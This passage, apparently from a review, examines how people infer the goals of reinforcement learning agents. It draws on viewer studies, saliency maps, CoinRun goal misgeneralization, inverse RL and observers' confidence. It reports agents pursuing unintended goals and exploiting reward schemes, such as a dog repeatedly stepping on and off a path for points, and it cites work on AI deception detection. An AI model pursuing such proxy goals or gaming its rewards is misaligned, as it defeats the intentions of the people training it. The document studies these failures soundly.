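| Knowledge | 36 | "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto, because he memorized it" |
| Decision making | 50 | "thinks whether he can take the third one" |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | "it is just mapping certain actions to certain states" |

The last example describes the table almost exactly. The remark about memorising tiles is also reasonable for a trained agent, since its numbers steer it away from the holes. But another viewer said the agent remembered moving from one tile to another and finding a lake there. The table holds no record of particular moves, and early in training a fall may leave the table unchanged. A viewer who thinks the agent has this kind of memory will expect it to avoid that hole on the next attempt, and may be wrong.

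The viewer who thought the agent was considering the third row overestimated how much it deliberates. The agent only compares four numbers for the square it is on.

Some viewers also thought that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. If the character never slips, a route along the edge of the holes is worth exactly as much as an equally long route well clear of them, but a viewer who expects a cautious agent would predict the second. The remark that the agent was trying to get across as quickly as possible has better support, because γ makes shorter routes worth more. With γ at 0.9, reaching the goal on the fifth move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66 points, at the start, compared with 0.43 on the ninth.

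Hilpert and colleagues caution that they may have encouraged viewers to use human terms. One of their two main questions was "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?", and the character on the screen was an elf. A viewer who answered by describing thoughts may only have been following the question's wording.

### A cleaning robot and a robot arm

In a second study, the researchers replaced the elf with a cone-shaped cleaning robot, the holes with vases and the ice with a floor. They also added a simulated robot arm that learned to push a box of medicine across a table. The arm's policy used neural networks instead of a lookup table. Thirty-four people watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and gave 816 written answers.

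The four themes appeared again, but Hilpert and colleagues had designed the questionnaire to examine them in more detail, so their reappearance does not show that people would have raised them unprompted. The researchers had also told participants the robots' objectives and rewards before the videos, so a viewer who wrote that the cleaning robot wanted to "avoid breaking any furniture" was repeating the briefing. Statements that went beyond the briefing are more informative. One viewer thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants to learn where the obstacles were, but its table contains squares and moves, and nothing that corresponds to a quadrant. Another wrote that the arm wanted to place the medicine safely for the patient, but the patient was only part of the researchers' story. The arm's reward depended on the box's distance from its target and on delivering the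 box.

People's answers changed as the robots improved. Viewers of the first clips often said that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but by the last clips they hardly ever did. Some explicitly declined to attribute a purpose to the robot, and one wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind".

Viewers also judged the robots' progress fairly well. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, and the rewards the robots collected showed the same reversal. People can evidently tell that a machine is improving even when they are wrong about how it improves.

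People who misunderstand how an agent learns can train it less effectively. Hilpert and colleagues describe experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people taught agents with rewards and punishments. The teachers used rewards as messages, as if the agent would work out what they meant, and kept doing so even when this held back the agent's learning.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot dog to follow a path to a door and gives it a point whenever it steps onto the path. The teacher means "yes, go that way", and does nothing when the dog steps off. If the dog uses Q-learning, it can step off and on again, earning another point each time, and the update rule will raise the estimated value of doing so. The teacher may conclude that the dog is being stubborn.

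### Predicting the next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether people's beliefs about a trained agent helped them predict its actions. Their 124 participants at Oregon State University were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack something in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points by damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies took damage. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the target, gave their reasons and then saw what the agent did.

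One group watched the agent without any explanation of its choices. A second group also saw saliency maps, which are images that highlight what most affected the agent's calculations. A third saw bars that broke down the future reward the agent expected from each possible attack, for example into points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars.

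Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to another and did not improve with practice. At four of the decision points, at least 75 per cent of the people given no explanations predicted correctly. When the agent did something counterintuitive, however, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In one case, 77 per cent of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, either because it was the weakest enemy or because it posed the greatest threat to the agent's allies. The agent attacked a different enemy, and one participant who predicted this explained that destroying a fort would earn more points than destroying a tank.

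The people who expected the agent to defend its allies had some basis for this, since it lost points when its allies were hurt. They attributed roughly the right aims to it but misjudged how much each one counted.

Afterwards, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions. Only 46 of the 124 mentioned that it was maximising its score, and 36 of those had seen the reward bars. The researchers scored each description, deducting a little for mistakes such as saying that the agent tried to preserve its own health. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but also made the worst predictions of any group at three decision points, apparently because they tried to take everything into account. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020),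 a longer article on the experiment, reports that the combined explanation also required disproportionate mental effort.

People who described the agent in human terms could still understand it. The description with the highest score began by calling the agent "worried about damaging its allies". Eight people noticed a real flaw in the agent's estimates: it expected large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. One of the eight said that it seemed "afraid of what might happen".

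The flaw came from the learning rule. This agent used SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the best one available. Some of its actions during training were random and hit allies, so its estimates allowed for future accidents. The random actions stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same. Eight people noticed the problem, all of whom had seen the reward bars as well as the agent's behaviour.

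### Selfish agents and hateful ones

People seem to be better at judging an agent's aims when those aims affect them directly. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played a game called Coins with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the basic version, a player earns one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

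The researchers trained selfish agents to maximise their own points and prosocial agents to balance their points with the other player's. They also made clumsy versions of each by overriding half of the agent's chosen moves. Without seeing these settings, players rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent was.

Players found agents set to be prosocial much warmer than those set to be selfish, and steady agents more competent than clumsy ones. In the third study, each person met only one agent and rated it after a single round. Even then, whether the agent was selfish or prosocial accounted for about a quarter of the variation in warmth ratings, and clumsiness for about a seventh of the variation in competence ratings. Players who thought an agent was warmer were also more likely to choose another round with it over playing alone.

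These players correctly detected a difference in what the agents had learned to pursue. Some went further, including one who described a selfish agent as "hateful and mean to me" and wanted to erase it from the game. But the agent's training gave no weight, positive or negative, to the other player's points. A hateful agent would pass up a nearby coin of its own colour to take one of the player's from across the room, while a selfish agent would take the nearby one. When the player's coins are closer, the two behave the same way. McKee and colleagues did not ask players to predict such choices, so we cannot tell whether the angry player expected spite or was just annoyed at losing points.

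### Starting from the goal or the program

People may find it easier to predict an agent's behaviour from a stated goal than to infer its goal from its behaviour. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 people either a goal, written as a list of facts that a robot had to make true, or a reward, written as a table of points it could earn, and asked which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. The robots moved a suitcase, stacked blocks or drove a passenger. People chose correctly 93 per cent of the time from goals and 91 per cent from rewards, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

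Another 15 people did the reverse, watching a robot and then specifying a goal or a set of rewards that would produce what they had seen. They were right only 18 per cent of the time with goals and 47 per cent with rewards. Their most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true during the task but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when it had already put the suitcase down.

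People seem to have mistaken a step for a purpose here, but they may instead have misunderstood what to list. When the researchers added animations showing when each fact stopped being true, five new participants got 73 per cent of the goals right.

The high prediction scores also come from simple tasks in which the robot pursued its stated objective perfectly. A trained agent may not do this, as with the heating controller that learned to regulate the hallway's temperature.

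People take an agent's program into account if they can see it. In *People's evaluation of programs that drive agents' behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2022), 200 people, most of whom had never programmed, learned a simple language for controlling a maze-solving robot. They then judged which program was better in each of 18 pairs. Their judgments depended on the programs themselves, including which other problems each could solve, as well as on how efficiently the robot moved.

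One program might list the exact turns for a particular maze, while another tells the robot to follow the left-hand wall. Both might take the robot along the same route, but only the second would be much use in a different maze. Bigelow and Ullman's participants seem to have understood this difference. The people who watched FrozenLake had no program to read, which may be one reason they assumed the agent remembered and thought like a human.

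### The names researchers choose

AI researchers can read a program, but they also choose the names of its parts. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a scathing paper called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, one of the three mistakes it focused on was "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope part of a program does before anyone has shown that it does so. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW. McDermott suggested that a programmer who had written a routine called UNDERSTAND should rename it something like G0034 and see whether anyone could be convinced that it understood.

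Hofstadter later made a similar complaint about programs whose data carried labels such as "water". The vocabulary of reinforcement learning can lead to the same mistake. In the update rule, "reward" is a number, r, that the program adds to another number, though the word suggests something that the agent enjoys or at least wants. The agent would learn in the same way if we called it the "increment". The name is therefore not evidence that the trained agent pursues reward, which has to be judged from its behaviour.

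Such names do not always mislead the people who use them. Anderson and colleagues called their agent's exaggerated expectation of penalties "paranoia", but also traced it to the random actions during training. A reader who saw only the label might expect the agent to distrust its allies.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Saliency maps seem to offer researchers a way to check their impressions. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports a case in which they worked well. Viewers with no expertise watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent was ordinary, and the other relied on coloured dots the researchers had added to the screen as hints. After the videos, 68 per cent of viewers thought the second agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, but after seeing saliency maps, 68 per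 cent correctly said it used the dots.

The viewers' first answer was reasonable, because an agent that keeps hitting a ball looks as if it is tracking the ball. The map gave them evidence that was missing from the agent's behaviour. The researchers could tell that the new answer was right because they had planted the dots themselves. Researchers rarely have this advantage when an agent learns from an unaltered game.

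In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to interpret learning agents. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used the maps to support claims about what an agent was doing, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

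One paper said that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. The agent might instead have learned to shoot at anything that moves, and the map would highlight the diver in both cases. The 43 claims that lacked further evidence are not necessarily wrong, but they were mostly untested interpretations of a picture.

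Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own agents' behaviour, using versions of two games that let them move objects. The first was a famous claim about Breakout, that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If this was because the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways. Instead, the highlighting became weaker when they moved the bricks, and the tunnel with them, to the left and stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting evidently depended on where the tunnel was. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels, but it does not rule out aiming, because the researchers did not measure where the agent sent the ball.

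The second test used Amidar, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, in which the map kept highlighting the score displayed on the screen. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early. The agent apparently used the score to decide where to go, which a viewer watching it dodge enemies would be unlikely to guess. But the highlighting stayed much the same whether the agent did well or badly, so the map could not show how the agent used the score.

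The third explanation came from experts watching the maps, where enemies in Amidar seemed to become more prominent as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to look out for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues checked 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the map highlighted it. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, and all were close to zero when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

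### Experts and everyone else

Few studies directly compare experts and lay people watching the same learning agent, so it is unclear whether expertise protects people from over-attribution. Hilpert and colleagues interviewed people with and without experience of reinforcement learning, but they interviewed only nine people, too few for a comparison, and pooled their answers. Anderson and colleagues excluded anyone who had studied AI. Most of the people who overlooked the ball-shaped robot's habit of driving in circles had a background in computer science, but that experiment had no comparison group of people without that background.

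The published claims about saliency maps do not fill this gap, because researchers chose which agents and moments to write about, while the viewers of FrozenLake had to comment on whatever they saw. A fair comparison would show both groups the same videos of an agent whose workings are known, such as the Breakout agent that relied on coloured dots. Researchers might suspect the dots sooner, or they might be just as sure as everyone else that the agent was watching the ball.

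## Why watching an agent succeed cannot always show its goal

More videos of the Breakout agent hitting the ball would have done little to correct the viewers who thought it was watching the ball, because an agent that did watch the ball would also have kept hitting it.

Suppose engineers train an agent in a video game where it starts at the left of each level and earns a point for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. After training, the agent jumps over pits, dodges monsters and reaches the coin. Its goal could be "get the coin" or "go right". Both goals predict the same actions in these levels, so an observer cannot tell which one the agent has by watching more of these levels.

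The example simplifies a real experiment with a game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and competently reached the end of the level.

### A thousand successes and two ignored coins

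Bayes' rule gives the confidence an observer should have in each goal. With two candidate goals, it is easiest to use odds:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | get the coin) / P(behaviour | go right).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the observer starts out 90 per cent sure that the agent seeks the coin, perhaps because the engineers rewarded it for coins, so the odds are 9 to 1. What the observer sees is equally likely under either goal, as with the heating controller watched while the doors are open. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are still 9 to 1 after a thousand successes.

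Now the engineers move the coin. Suppose an agent that seeks coins would ignore it 5 per cent of the time, through clumsiness, and an agent that goes right would ignore it 80 per cent of the time. If the agent ignores the coin, the odds that it seeks coins fall from 9 to 9 × 0.05/0.80 = 0.56, which is a probability of 36 per cent.

| What the observer sees | Chance if it seeks the coin | Chance if it goes right | Confidence in "get the coin" |
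|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 90% |
| A thousand ordinary successes | Same for both | Same for both | 90% |
| It ignores a moved coin | 5% | 80% | 36% |
| It ignores another | 5% | 80% | 3% |

The observer has learned more about the agent's goal from two levels with a moved coin than from a thousand ordinary ones. Success in ordinary levels is good evidence that the agent will succeed in the next ordinary level, but an observer can easily mistake growing confidence in that prediction for growing confidence about the goal. Experiments that measure people's confidence could test whether they make this mistake.

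The calculation holds only if success is equally likely under both goals. If coin-seekers succeeded in 99 per cent of ordinary levels and right-goers in 98 per cent, a thousand successes in a row would be about 25,000 times as likely from a coin-seeker as from a right-goer. But an observer would rarely know such rates precisely enough to rely on a difference of one percentage point.

### Coins collected by accident

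In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent that heads right may run into the coin on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They trained an agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59 per cent of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought its small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and pits.

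If we use the crude program's figure, a right-goer ignores the coin 44.5 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. One ignored coin then lowers the observer's confidence that the agent seeks the coin from 90 per cent to 50, and a second lowers it to 10. Collecting the coin raises it only to 94 per cent, because a right-goer often collects the coin too.

A better test is to put the coin where the agent would have to turn back for it. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. We would expect this from an agent trying to go right, but hardly ever from a competent agent trying to get the coin.

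### Allowing for mistakes

The figures of 5 and 80 per cent were assumptions. Researchers often derive such figures by treating the agent as noisily rational, which means that it usually chooses better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

An action's value is how well it serves the agent's goal, and β is how reliably the agent picks the best action. The agent chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always chooses the best action when β is large.

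Suppose β is 3 and the agent can either fetch the coin or carry on. For a coin-seeker, fetching the coin is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0, so it carries on with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 5 per cent. For a right-goer, carrying on is worth 1 and fetching the coin, which delays it, is worth 0.54, so it carries on with probability e³/(e³ + e^1.62), or about 80 per cent.

If the observer thinks the agent is less reliable and sets β to 1, they expect a coin-seeker to ignore the coin 27 per cent of the time and a right-goer to ignore it 61 per cent of the time. One ignored coin then lowers their confidence that the agent is a coin-seeker only from 90 per cent to 80. Two careful observers who disagree about the agent's competence can therefore watch the same level and reach quite different conclusions.

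People's judgments resemble this kind of calculation, at least in simple settings. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of agents moving through small mazes towards visible objects. People judged an agent's goal as it moved, judged it in hindsight, or predicted what the agent would do next. Their graded judgments fitted models that combine Bayes' rule with noisy rationality. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) extended such models to agents that plan only a few steps ahead. In one example, an agent uses up a key to get closer to a blue gem and then cannot reach the gem. Their program still infers that the gem was the agent's goal.

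These models let us calculate how sure a human judge should be of an agent's goal, given a list of possible goals, a starting confidence in each and an assumption about the agent's reliability. We can then compare that with how sure the judge is. But the list has to be complete enough. In both studies, the researchers supplied it, whereas someone watching a real agent has to think of the possible goals.

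### When the right goal is not on the list

Suppose an observer of the coin game considers only two goals, "get the coin" and "hunt monsters", and starts at 50 per cent for each. In each level the agent avoids every monster, which is ten times as likely if it wants the coin as if it hunts monsters. The observer should be 91 per cent sure that the agent wants the coin after one level, and 99.9 per cent sure after three. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no probability to "go right" because the observer never considered that goal.

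Now suppose another observer starts with 45 per cent for the coin, 5 per cent for going right and 50 per cent for hunting monsters. Confidence in the coin rises to 82 per cent after one level and 89 per cent after two, but it can never go above 90 per cent. The successes rule out hunting monsters without changing the 9 to 1 odds favouring the coin over going right.

So repeated success can be evidence of an agent's goal and still leave an observer much too confident. The first observer has learned that the agent is not hunting monsters, but has treated this as proof of the only other goal on the list.

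*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether anyone can list an agent's possible goals. It concludes that measures of goal-directedness are not objective and only indicate how well a particular formal model fits the system. That conclusion is stronger than the coin example requires. Observers can compare "get the coin" with "go right" without listing every other possible goal, if they treat the result only as a comparison between those two.

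### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The ambiguity in the coin example also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) noted that the same observed policy can be optimal for many different reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which actions are best. They also note that behaviour can never rule out a reward function that gives the same reward for everything, because every action is then equally good. The ambiguity matters when different reward functions fit everything seen so far but would lead to different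 actions somewhere else.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how ambiguous a noisily rational agent's reward function remains when an observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. On a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, a reward function can hold 256 separate numbers, one for each move from each square. The policy gives a probability for each move, but the four probabilities for a square must add up to 1, so only three are independent. The observer therefore learns 64 × 3 = 192 numbers, which leaves 64 undetermined.

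According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the undetermined part is a "potential", an arbitrary number attached to each state. For example, the engineers could add a point whenever the agent climbs a ladder and subtract one whenever it climbs down. If every level starts and ends on the ground, and we ignore the discount for later rewards, these points cancel out and do not affect the agent's behaviour. But if the engineers then add platforms that collapse, an agent that pursues those points could climb, fall off without losing the point, and climb again for another. An agent that pursued only the coin would have no reason to do this, even though the two had behaved identically until then.

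### A bad planner or a different goal

Observers usually assume that an agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. If observers assume nothing about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

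An agent whose goal is to collect coins, and which always chooses the best action for that goal, will collect them. So will an agent whose goal is to avoid coins but which always chooses the worst action for that goal. The two agents behave the same way in every possible level, so moving the coin does not reveal which goal an agent has.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not tell us which goal an agent has, because the two explanations are about equally simple. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns one into the other. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as an agent that wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy. They conclude that inferring an agent's goal requires assumptions that we cannot get from its behaviour.

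Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring human preferences. For a trained agent, the engineers have a good reason to reject the coin-hating explanation, because they know that training favoured actions that earned points. But someone who only watches the agent play does not have this knowledge of its training.

Less extreme mistakes are harder to dismiss. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise one elsewhere. If a coin-seeker overlooked moved coins 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio for an ignored coin would be 1, so the observer would learn nothing from it. Similarly, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that if we know neither what a language model believes nor what it wants, many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour.

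Even knowing the goal may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, aiming for the best results on average, and has learned exactly how patients respond to each. The hospital then uses it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything the AI has done so far. With one, it would expect treatment A to succeed for 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B for 80 per cent, and with the other, 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. Observers who have seen only the earlier patients cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

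Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out a choice. This is more likely when the new situation was already common in the data. For example, if most of the earlier patients had happened to have that blood pressure, observers would have known much more about what the AI expected.

### How much new situations help

An observer who can choose the situations is much better placed to identify an agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do well by the wrong goal in it while doing badly by the intended one. The levels with a moved coin are distinguishing.

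If such levels are rare, the wrong goal barely affects an agent's score. Suppose the coin is out of place in 10 of 1,000 levels, and an agent that goes right collects it in two of those ten. It then collects 992 of the 1,000 coins. An observer who sees only this total will probably put the eight failures down to clumsiness. Looking at the ten unusual levels separately would show that the agent goes right wherever the coin is.

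Training has the same weakness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still be close to optimal in training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. They also studied training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If an agent ignores moved coins, such a method will tend to give it more levels with moved coins. In their experiments, these methods produced fewer agents with the wrong goal than ordinary training, but did not eliminate them.

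A little variety in training can greatly change what an agent pursues. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to seek them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

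Theory also suggests that observing an agent in a few well-chosen situations can be enough to identify its goal. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely redesign an agent's surroundings can remove all the ambiguity that matters with a few experiments, if the agent always acts optimally. Cao and colleagues showed that, for noisily rational agents, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this with two or three environments.

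The choice of situations in which to observe an agent can matter more than their number. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. They then had a program learn a reward function from demonstrations in some of 50 grid layouts. When they chose layouts that complemented each other, four or five were enough on average for the program to act perfectly in layouts it had not seen. Randomly chosen demonstrations covered slightly more layouts, about five, but gave worse results.

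These results depend on demanding assumptions. Larian and colleagues' teacher already knew the correct reward, which is what an observer is trying to find out. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that experiments on behaviour could identify a goal only if the agent saw everything relevant, pursued its goal optimally and generalised perfectly to new environments, and the observer could design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

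An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how changing an agent's situation can reveal what its success hides. They told a language model to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always picked up the key it needed. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, though the key was now useless. The runs with the locked door could not have shown whether the model treated the key only as a means of reaching the square or also as a goal in itself.

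Ruling out one goal can also leave several others. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent might have been going right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. To find out which, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "go right" predicted its movements better. Yet the part of the program that estimated future reward gave its highest scores just before the wall.

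## How confident observers are when they name an agent's goal

Someone who has watched only the ordinary levels of the coin game should be no surer that the agent is trying to get the coin than they were at the start. To test whether people are this cautious, experimenters have to ask them both what an agent's goal is and how sure they are.

### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

Calibration is the match between how confident observers are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated observers are 70 per cent confident in their answers, about 70 per cent of those answers are correct. Observers who can't tell which of two goals an agent has can still be perfectly calibrated, as long as they say they are 50 per cent sure.

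*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between how much confidence people express and how well they can tell their right judgments from their wrong ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each name the goals of ten agents and each get six right. Ana is 60 per cent sure of every answer, so her confidence matches her accuracy but doesn't show which answers are right. Ben is 95 per cent sure of his six right answers and 75 per cent sure of his four wrong ones. His average confidence, 87 per cent, is much too high, but anyone who knew this pattern could pick out all his mistakes from how sure he was of each answer.

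Measuring whether people are surer of their correct answers requires a confidence rating for each answer. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), an experiment on spotting deepfake videos, found that people's confidence was higher than their accuracy on two sets of videos. But participants rated their confidence only after finishing each set, so the ratings can't be matched to individual answers.

Many experiments have observers rate their confidence in words instead of percentages, and "confident" could mean 90 per cent sure to one person and 60 per cent to another. The clearest sign of overconfidence on such a scale is confident answers being right no more often than guesses.

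### Four agents in one maze

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to name the goals of trained agents and to say how confident they were. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) The agents played *Ms. Pacman*, a game in which the player steers a character round a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, during which the character can eat them too.

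The researchers trained four agents with different reward functions. One agent earned a point for each dot, and another for each energy pill or blue ghost. A third earned half a point for every time step it survived, while the fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

They then gave 100 people online a series of moments from the game, each with an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. Participants had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They also rated each answer on a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

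- a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map highlighting what on the screen most influenced that action.

| Explanation | All answers right (%) | Confident answers (of 400) | Confident answers right (%) | Other answers right (%) |
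|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0 | 271 | 57 | 46 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9 | 180 | 37 | 34 |
| Next action | 28.7 | 220 | 28 | 30 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 188 | 24 | 22 |

"Confident" here includes "very confident". The last three columns are calculations from the counts that Towers and colleagues published for each level of confidence. In total, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38 per cent of those were right, compared with 31 per cent of the other 741.

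Nearly all of that difference comes from the video. With the other three explanations, confident answers were right 29 per cent of the time and other answers 28 per cent, so confidence barely predicted accuracy.

### Confident answers about a single move

Of the four sentences, the one about the next action is closest to the coin example, because one move often fits several goals. If there are dots and an energy pill on the left and a ghost on the right, the sentence "the agent will go left" might be true of the agent that eats dots, the one that hunts ghosts and the one that tries to survive.

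Towers and colleagues explained what each of the four agents would do at the same 20 moments in the game, so all four goals were equally likely beforehand. The best possible score for a perfect reasoner is therefore the number of different moves the agents would make, divided by four. If all four would go left, the explanation does not help identify the goal, and the best score is 25 per cent. If two would go left and two right, the explanation rules out half the goals, and the best score is 50 per cent. Towers and colleagues do not report how often the agents' moves coincided, but in a corridor, where there are only two ways to go, the limit would normally be 50 per cent or less.

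When people were given the sentence instead of the video, they got 115 of the 400 questions right, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. They were still confident in 220 of their answers. Judging by their accuracy, the sentence left out most of the useful information in the video, but the share of confident answers fell only from 68 to 55 per cent.

Observers who were very confident did no better. They got 10 of 48 answers right (20.8 per cent), compared with 12 expected from guessing, a difference too small to show that they did worse than chance. Towers and colleagues state that accuracy fell with each step up in confidence, but it was practically level across the three middle steps, at 29, 29 and 30 per cent, and only nine answers were at the bottom of the scale. Confidence seems to have been unrelated to accuracy in this condition, rather than inversely related to it.

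People may have mistaken an easy sentence for an informative one. They rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, and the sentence averaged 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the video's 3.56. Correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones for the sentence (p = 0.029), but not for the other explanations. Towers and colleagues suggest that people who took longer were imagining how the move could serve each goal.

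### Do people refuse to believe that an agent wants to lose?

With the next-action sentence, each of the four goals was the right answer 100 times, but people chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die, though they think this needs more research.

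The figures only partly support this idea. People chose "lose a life" somewhat too rarely, but they avoided choosing energy pills and ghosts much more, even though that is a sensible goal for a player. They may have favoured the two most familiar goals instead of rejecting the irrational one.

A preference for one answer can look like skill. People correctly identified the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time, by far their best result with the sentence. But participants chose "survive" for 36 per cent of the questions, and a person who chose it that often at random would have identified the surviving agent 36 per cent of the time.

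People accepted that an agent was trying to lose when the evidence supported it. They identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5 per cent of the time from its reward forecasts, which were the only ones with negative rewards. Their accuracy was close to chance for the other three agents, whose forecasts differed only in the size and timing of positive rewards.

### When people were less sure, and when they had reason to be sure

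The video results are more favourable to people's judgment. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent for neutral answers to 56 per cent for confident ones and 60 per cent for very confident ones. Guessing would be right only 25 per cent of the time, so people who said they were confident about the video were not obviously exaggerating. However, the gap in accuracy between confident and other answers is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

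Even with the video, people confused similar goals. When the agent was trying to eat dots, 41 people named that goal and 46 said the agent was after energy pills and ghosts. An agent that hunts ghosts will also eat dots on the way, so a short clip may fit both goals.

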